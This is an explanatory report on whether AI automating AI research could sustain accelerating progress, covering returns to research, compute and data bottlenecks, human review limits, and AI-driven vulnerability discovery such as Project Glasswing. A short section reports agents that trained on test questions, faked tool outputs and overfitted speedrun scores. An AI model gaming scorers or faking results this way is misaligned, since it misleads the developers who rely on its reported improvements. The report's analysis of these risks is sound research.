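But the return may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be twice as high and above the threshold. A trial that compares two recent models would be better evidence. In METR's November pilot, which made such a comparison, people with the newer model worked 1.8 times as fast. That speedup would meet the 15% threshold only if fewer than four ECI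 points separated the two models, and only if it applied to research as a whole, not just to a task that suits AI unusually well.

### If algorithms are improving faster

The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates the gain from better algorithms and data at about tenfold a year. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, while Ho tries to include post-training, where reasoning models made much of their progress. He treats his figure as a rough guess, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

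The table shows how the threshold changes across this range when research effort grows threefold a year and the response of capability to efficiency is fixed at 6.5.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

At tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated return of 9%, so the same evidence implies that the loop can already sustain an acceleration. The conclusion changes at about sevenfold growth, well inside Ho's interval, but only if the fourfold gain applies to all research effort. If the gain applies only to people's work and the return is 3%, the loop can't sustain an acceleration even at fiftyfold growth.

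Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, because it means the same progress took more work. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. If such compute makes up 10% of a company's research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows about 4.3-fold that year. With tenfold growth in efficiency, the threshold then rises from 7% back to almost 10%, just above the estimated 9%.

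Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much companies spend on it and their efficiency estimate dates from before coding agents were in wide use. The second reason also counts against simply inserting Ho's tenfold figure, because both growth rates should come from the same period and Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently. Dividing a recent rate of progress by an older rate of hiring and chip-buying makes research look more productive than it is.

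Ho gives another reason to doubt a high return. Some new algorithms save more compute in larger models, so part of the measured progress came from training larger models rather than from more research. He came to think a software-driven explosion was less likely than he had thought, even though his own figure for progress, taken alone, makes one look more likely.

### How a weaker loop can still double the pace

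A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose the loop's strength, which is the product of the three terms, is 0.5, and new staff and chips raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. The more capable AI that results adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. As long as staff and chips keep growing, efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without the loop. With a strength of 0.75, it would grow four times as fast, and with 0.9, ten times. But if the company stops adding staff and chips, it no longer gets the initial 1%, and growth fades.

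METR's factor of two could therefore come from a loop with only half the strength it needs to sustain itself. It could also be the early effect of a stronger loop, because the full effect takes several generations of models to build up. This calculation is simplified, since larger training runs also raise capability directly, but it shows why we can't tell from the size of an acceleration whether it would last without outside help.

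In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model. He defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. It is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and if it is below 1, the effects die out. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing the ratio, because the company works through both the boosts and the difficulties faster.

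A company could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing at first. If the reproduction number is 1.05 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most about 10% a year. Even with a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect can grow no more than 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the company adds, because each gain has to wait for the next model. Releasing a new model every three months would raise that limit to about fivefold a year.

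In Burtsev's model, several companies can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose an improvement at one of two companies produces 0.7 times as much further improvement there, and another 0.4 times as much at its rival through published ideas, hiring or shared tools. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, every improvement produces 1.1 times as much in the next generation across the two companies. Each company would measure a loop of 0.7 from its own improvements alone and conclude that it was safely below the threshold.

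### After full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether better software could keep progress accelerating without more chips once AI does all the research.

The answer depends mainly on the return to research. Ord shows why by replacing the number of researchers in Jones's equation with compute multiplied by efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With compute fixed, the gain in efficiency per year is then proportional to

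*A*^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means the return to research is above 1. The other two terms in the calibration drop out because we assume here that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues treat Anthropic's fourfold gain as a gain in all research effort, and on their figures a 1% gain in efficiency currently adds only about 0.6%.

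With their return to research of 1, a fully automated company would be exactly on the threshold, and with the 2.1 implied by Ho's guess, it would be well above it. According to Epoch AI, earlier estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1, and Ho notes that Eth and Davidson considered the threefold figure for software progress too low. So even if the loop can't keep accelerating by itself today, it could do so after full automation, even if ideas remained just as hard to find.

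The two analyses also treat AI's contribution to research differently. Eth and Davidson assume a formula for how research labour and experimental compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody understands intelligence well enough to write such a formula, and that measuring how much more research gets done with a better model would make one unnecessary. Their approach is safer for judging the present, but the effect it measures may change abruptly when people are no longer involved in the research. Eth and Davidson's approach can give some insight into that later stage, provided that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold back the extra AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this condition, which is disputed.

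Ord adds that this is a model of a "labour explosion", since AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. That makes it conservative in one respect, because automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Revenue and chips

So far, computing power has counted as an outside input. But more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. A company on this path could keep accelerating even if its algorithms alone could not sustain it. With this economic loop, the condition of Cunningham and colleagues has three parts:

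strength of the research loop + money spent on training compute and data + money spent on compute for research > 1

Each spending term depends on how much revenue or funding an increase in capability brings in. A rough calculation suggests the economic loop could matter about as much as the research loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year over the same period, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. If a company's spending on training compute grows in proportion to its revenue, multiplying that 8% by 6.5 gives about 0.5. Adding the 0.6 from the research loop gives 1.1, even without counting spending on research compute.

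This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Some of that revenue came from new customers for existing models and would have grown without better ones. Leading companies also pay for much of their computing with investors' money, which depends on how much investors expect AI to earn. If investors lost confidence, spending on chips could fall while models were still improving. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration because they expect those loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

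The economic loop can run through a single company's revenue or through the whole economy. There is much less evidence of the economy-wide loop. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

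In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software could help engineers design better chips, which would help run more software research. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The researchers assume full automation of software research, so the six years do not show how soon companies will achieve it. With bottlenecks, growth becomes infinite only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

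Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares software with two hardware loops, also assuming that AI has already automated AI research. It puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements based on a qualitative argument. If they are right, fixing the number of chips removes the two loops most likely to sustain an acceleration, but still leaves about a 50% chance that software would do so by itself.

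### Why the models reach infinity

Ord thinks models like these reach infinity too easily, because their equations let each gain feed back instantly. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose that AI starts with a capability of 1 and that in each six-month generation it gains the square of its current capability. It reaches 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after eighteen months and 1,806 after two years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability stays finite because it increases in separate steps. If it grew continuously under the same equation, it would become infinite at six months.

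Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for them all to fit. If building a model always takes some minimum time, capability stays finite however much each generation adds. He therefore considers the normal case for a strong loop to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Such growth can still be too fast to manage, as the rise from 1 to 1,806 in two years shows. But because capability stays finite, the simulated six years are better read as the point by which the model must have stopped describing reality.

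### Acceleration in only some abilities

The calibration treats capability as a single number, but only narrow capabilities, those that help find better algorithms, feed back into AI research. When Cunningham and colleagues model broad capabilities separately, the condition for narrow capabilities to accelerate does not depend on them. AI research could therefore keep accelerating even if AI improved only slowly at tasks such as managing a project or treating patients.

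A narrow acceleration could happen if more efficient training were enough to make AI better than people at writing algorithms, but other work also required data that nobody had collected. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include other work that a computer can check quickly, such as much of mathematics and software development, so it would still affect the economy, but very unevenly. The economic loop would be weaker than in a broad acceleration, because abilities useful only inside an AI company bring in little revenue.

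Acceleration in one narrow area might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that tries to improve a benchmark score and discovers an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples while in use. Those models could then learn many of the abilities for which training data had been lacking.

### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI helps with some parts much more than others, which can produce an acceleration that soon runs out. Suppose that half of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one that it cannot. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole run about 1.8 times as efficient. However much further that process improves, the whole run can't become more than twice as efficient. The loop might start above the threshold, but it weakens as the other process takes up a larger share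 of the remaining compute.

Some processes also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, so it can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to be especially helpful in making models cheaper to run.

Lower running costs create a loop of their own, because the company can afford more AI researchers, who may find further savings. In the model, this could push the total over the threshold even when the core loop alone falls short. But in METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. If the same is true elsewhere, running more copies of the same agent adds little, and the loop needs better agents to keep going.

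Burtsev shows how a whole approach to AI could run out in the same way. In his model, research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is how far the field has come towards the limit of its current approach. If the boost from AI stays fixed at 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and drops below 1 after 60% of the way. Until then, the acceleration is self-sustaining, and measurements taken during it might not show that it is about to end. A new architecture or training method could move the limit further away and start another period of acceleration.

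## What could slow or stop the loop?

AI agents make one input to research, skilled thinking, much more plentiful. Progress also needs computing power for experiments, larger training runs, good data, reliable tests and people's attention, and any of these that grows more slowly could hold the loop back. Some of these limits would only slow an acceleration, while others could end it.

### Too few chips for experiments

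Suppose a company has 10 researchers and enough chips for 10 experiments a week. It adds AI agents that do the work of 90 more researchers, but buys no more chips. If every idea needs a full-size experiment, the company still tests only 10 ideas a week. Research speeds up anyway if the agents can choose experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much the other grows. The table shows how much research output rises if labour and compute start out equally important and only labour grows.

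| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the output | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Output can still grow a lot before it reaches a ceiling. If compute had a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the ceiling for a σ of 0.5 would be 10 times the original output.

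In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for a company that has replaced its researchers with AI and has a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when the return to research is above 1, the condition for full automation given earlier. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, the return has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. If discoveries worked that way, a fixed staff of human researchers could already have kept progress accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

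They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, so companies that can easily replace workers with compute should have shifted their spending towards compute. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The first version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, so when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. The second version counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because experiments need more compute as frontier models get larger. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. The companies therefore belong in the top row of the table under the first version and in the bottom row under the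 second.

The data are a serious problem, though better data might not have made the two versions agree. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version measures experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The first estimate has a different weakness. Companies were making their training runs larger throughout the period, and the model may wrongly treat this growth as a response to cheaper chips.

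Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute, mentioned earlier, puts experiments and other research training at 90%, which is nine times as much as the final training runs, not one-third as much. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, but a 27-fold gap shows how little outsiders know about this input. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar splits for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

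The large share shows that experiments matter, but not how well better thinking could replace them. A company that spends nine-tenths of its compute on experiments would suffer if it ran short of compute, but would also gain a lot from agents that could tell which experiments to skip. OpenAI's survey of its researchers is slightly more informative. They said they would give up about 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep their coding agents, so they seem to value a given percentage of compute somewhat more than the same percentage of headcount. If we take their answers literally and set σ to 1, compute gets a weight of about 59%, and the return needed for a self-sustaining acceleration rises from 2 to about 2.4.

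Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when people work faster. In the spring, when its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through such gains would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. That is close to the table's result for σ = 0.5, where 40 times the labour gives 1.95 times the output. Redwood Research published a reply whose author expects a 40-fold speed-up of people's work to much more than double the pace. One argument for this view is that a researcher working 40 times as fast would avoid the duplicated work that would often occur among 40 times as many researchers.

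The evidence from October fits either view. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive, and AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, then productivity gains speed up progress about as little as Anthropic thought. If the true productivity gain was closer to fourfold, the effect is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having a company randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

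### Better algorithms may need larger training runs

Even if agents find better training methods with few experiments, the methods may not help much until the company trains a larger model. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where those gains came from by replacing a small modern model's newer components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

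Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together made training less than 10 times as efficient. Their effects overlapped, so the measured total gain was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. By published estimates, innovations that the experiments left out added less than another factor of 10. The team could therefore explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, out of the supposed 22,000.

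Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The team compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. The other innovation that depends on scale was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text.

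At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. Much of the steady improvement that algorithms seem to have made over the LSTM through the years came from using the same two innovations in ever larger training runs, as the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year.

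Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger for the loop with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If algorithm quality and compute are both 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers make the algorithms 100 times better and the company adds no compute, capability is still 100. If the company then increases its compute tenfold, capability rises to 10,000. A loop running on a fixed number of chips could therefore produce much better algorithms that nobody could use until more chips were added.

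A milder version also weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale, compared with threefold in their own calibration. For the loop to sustain itself with threefold growth, each extra point on Epoch's capability index would have to raise research effort by 15%. That threshold rises to about 18% with 2.5-fold growth and about 42% with 1.5-fold growth.

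However, the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while some frontier models have a trillion. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations. The study also covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether the gains from reasoning models depend on scale in the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do such runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at their existing scale. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because few people have had a strong reason to look for them.

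### Running short of good data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He includes both better filtering of pretraining text and the examples and practice tasks that companies spend large sums on for post-training. If he is right, agents that improve training code are working on the less important part of the problem. Karpathy's nanochat project fits this view, since a new dataset shortened training more than the agent's 20 code changes did.

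Gundlach and colleagues found less support for the argument in pretraining. The published estimates they reviewed put the gain from better data selection at most at threefold, although they consider those estimates highly uncertain. Post-training data may matter more, but their study doesn't measure its effect.

Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, since a company can remove the same bad text only once. Post-training data can keep growing, because AI systems can help write the tasks and build the environments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more optimistic account of past progress, in which most improvements to algorithms let a model learn more from each example. A company with such algorithms needs less new data, so the loop itself would ease the shortage.

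Training data can get worse when models write it, because rare facts can disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model mentions it at the same rate. There is about a 37% chance that 10,000 documents written by the model will all omit the fact, and if they do, a successor trained only on them can't learn it. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, more rare material is lost with each generation and can't be recovered. Researchers often call this model collapse.

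Companies can avoid the worst effects of training on model-written text by keeping the original human text in the training data. They can also check what the model writes. If a model writes ten programs and a test shows that two of them work, the test has supplied information that the model did not have. Data checked this way can improve the next model, so a shortage of human data is less of a problem for programming and mathematics than for subjects where nobody can check the answers automatically.

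### Diminishing returns from the same agents

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) developed the apple-picking model, which helped explain the results of the NanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues consider the model some of the best evidence against a lasting acceleration.

Suppose a tree has 10 apples per metre of height, and the first agent can reach three metres. It picks 30 apples, and a successor that can reach four metres picks 10 more. If every new model adds one metre of reach, every generation picks another 10 apples, so the company makes steady progress but never speeds up. Progress accelerates only if each generation adds more reach than the last one did, or arrives sooner.

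Some of the first improvements that agents make are ones that people would have made later. The agents bring those gains forward, which leaves people with harder improvements to find. A company that measured its progress just after adopting agents could therefore see an acceleration that consisted partly of gains it would otherwise have made in later years.

New architectures, chips and training methods keep creating opportunities for easy gains, because each comes with code that nobody has tuned yet and that agents can tune quickly. How long this can go on depends on who invents them. If only people can, the pace of human ideas still limits the whole process, even if agents do nearly all the tuning.

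### Scores that stop measuring progress

Agents search for whatever raises the score, and some changes raise it without making the model better. Earlier examples include agents that trained on test questions, a system that faked tool outputs, and speedrun entries fitted too closely to the target. This is a safety problem, and it can also slow research, because a company that builds on false improvements wastes training runs and may make its models worse.

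The problem grows as real improvements get harder to find. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 20 real improvements and 5 tricks that fool the scorer. If the company keeps all 25, a fifth of what it keeps is worthless. If another 1,000 attempts later produce only 5 real improvements and 5 tricks, half of what it keeps from them is worthless. A more capable agent may find more real improvements, but it may also find more tricks.

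Developers can rerun successful changes on new data, hide some of the tests from the agent, or try the changes in a larger model. These checks work well for training speed, which is easy to remeasure, but they are slower and more expensive for open-ended research. Anthropic's agents found a method for supervising stronger models that did not transfer cleanly to production models, and only a further test on those models could reveal this. If every promising result needs such a test, the compute available for experiments again becomes a limit.

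### People who review and choose

At Anthropic, engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. The company can therefore use only as much code as people can review, and delays from review can appear suddenly.

Suppose reviewers can handle 10 changes a day on average, and changes arrive at random times. In the standard model of a queue, the average time in days from submission to approval is one divided by the reviewers' daily capacity minus daily arrivals. Approval takes about a fifth of a day when 5 changes arrive daily, one day when 9 arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. With more than 10 arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing, and faster agents lengthen it by submitting more changes.

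Anthropic's engineers merge far more code than before despite the need for review, and Claude now reviews changes too. But it misses many bugs, so people still have to check the code. A hidden bug in research code is especially harmful if it makes a bad idea look good and other researchers build on the result.

Choosing what to work on may be harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an engineer's career. A new employee fixes an export button reported as broken, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's judgement about goals, and considers this the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

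How long a shortage of human judgement lasts depends on whether AI only becomes more efficient or also takes over tasks that people do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: the company gets more AI research from each unit of compute, and a smaller share of tasks requires people. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for neglecting another. If the human share stays fixed, running more AI researchers brings less and less benefit, much as in Amdahl's law. If each generation of AI takes over some of the remaining human tasks, the limit on that benefit keeps rising. The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, so it can't show whether a company that no longer needs human judgement would then be short of chips.

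### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips and electricity limits the loop, because better algorithms alone don't increase either. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Spending doesn't have to grow that fast, because the price of computing falls. But even if an industry that spends $100 billion a year only tripled its spending annually, it would spend $8.1 trillion a year after four years, roughly a quarter of US economic output. Spending can't keep growing at that rate unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

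Local opposition may matter sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Some of those companies may build elsewhere, so the figures overstate the computing power that the industry will permanently lose. Delays still reduce growth. So do restrictions on releasing models, since a company that sells less has less money for chips. (Deliberate slowdowns are a separate matter, covered later.)

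A chip shortage would also worsen several of the other limits. A company would have less compute for agents and experiments, and would have to put off the larger training runs in which new algorithms may work best.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

According to the passages that thezvi reproduces, METR examined algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute and data inside Anthropic and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Because it also saw no strong diminishing returns, METR concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it is "not confident" in its assessment of the bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

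This is better evidence about Anthropic than the public data, because METR saw the company's own records, while Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research. The finding also fits much of the evidence above. Algorithms that need larger training runs don't hold a company back while its training runs keep growing, and the limits on money and power may take longer than a year to matter.

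METR's conclusion is narrower than it may sound. A limit can stop progress from speeding up without stopping progress itself, as with the agents that reach one metre higher each time. METR's four areas also leave out human review, research judgement and scorers that agents learn to exploit. A company could have all the chips and data it needed for the year and still gain little from more agents because its researchers couldn't keep up with the results.

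According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. A fuller account might have helped outsiders answer the question about substitution, because Anthropic knows how its use of experimental compute changed as agents took on more of the work.

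## How does AI help build better security tools?

Human review limits both computer security and AI research, but outsiders can see much more of what happens in security. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the company's research bottlenecks, but it regularly publishes how many security flaws its models have found and how many of those flaws people have fixed.

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change that fixes it. Most of the public evidence is about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Its maintainers, who accept or reject changes, are often volunteers.

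### From a flaw to a fix

In 2026, Claude found a flaw in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program copied text into a 32-byte space without checking the length, so longer text would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Dealing with a flaw like this takes five steps.

1. Search the code. An agent reads it, guesses where it might fail and tries inputs that could make it fail. Models can now do this with little help. Older tools use "fuzzing", which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash.
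2. Confirm the flaw. AI can often produce an input that triggers the failure. It is harder to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source projects, gives the example of a program that only administrators can run. If it lets them do what administrators may do anyway, that is no vulnerability. Evaluating one report can take hours or days.
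3. Write a patch. For OpenSC, this could be a line that rejects text that is too long. AI can propose such patches. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels where a proposed patch came from and offers to work with the maintainer on a finished one.
4. Test the patch. A computer can check that the bad input no longer causes a failure and that the project's existing tests still pass. Maintainers have to judge whether the patch breaks anything the tests don't cover.
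5. Deploy it. The maintainers release a new version, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Companies often test an update on their own systems first.

### Systems that search and patch

The US defence research agency DARPA tried to automate most of these steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Teams used language models to build "cyber reasoning systems" that searched millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities to patch, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. The organisers had planted many of the flaws, so they could tell exactly which of those a system had missed, which isn't possible with ordinary software.

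AI companies built similar systems. Google's Big Sleep searches for flaws, and its CodeMender, announced in October 2025, also writes patches. That month OpenAI announced Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, an agent that looks for flaws, tries to trigger them in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, March 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched code-security products within a month. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's product reduces much of a security review to a few clicks, but a user still has to approve each patch.

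### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest of these efforts. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, so they could secure their own software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

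Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a survey. The survey covered only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners that had found many vulnerabilities could have been more likely to respond.

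Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, since the flaws are in private code or remain secret until people have had time to fix them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls this "a big problem". It also rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. But the security company XBOW, which tested the model, calls it a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own benchmark.

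Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
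| Patched | 629 |

Not every flaw goes through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. But many of the flaws that the firms confirmed have not yet been reported.

Better models have made this backlog longer. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Claude had added almost 9,000 candidates in less than four weeks, while the firms had reviewed only a few hundred. Even at 1,000 reviews a month, the firms would need more than two and a half years to review the remaining candidates. A model that found twice as many flaws would lengthen the backlog without getting any more of them fixed.

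### How many of the findings are real?

By Anthropic's count, the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so few were false alarms. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. For example, if nine out of ten findings are real but three of those nine are duplicates, the rate is 90%, even though there are only six different flaws.

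Duplicates were common. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 1,654 were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The number of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November, mainly because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates. Maintainers may already have spent time on some of those duplicates by then.

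The most detailed check by a maintainer comes from curl, a data transfer tool built into much other software. The project signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October to send maintainers findings they can assess. A few days later, it received 45 vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

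| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the rate the outside firms found, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Both rates can be accurate, because a firm can reproduce a bug and call it real while the maintainers, who know how people use the software, decide that no attacker could do much with it. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

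The share of vulnerabilities is probably higher in most other projects than in curl, because people have searched curl for flaws for decades and it recently raised its bar for what counts as one. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a better result. Of 97 of the scanner's findings that were checked, 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

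Claude also overrates how serious flaws are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They agreed that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells data that help companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits when people distrust other ratings, but the reviewers working with Anthropic found a similar pattern.

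Maintainers decide what to fix first partly by severity. If nearly every report is marked urgent, the label no longer helps them choose.

### How many are fixed?

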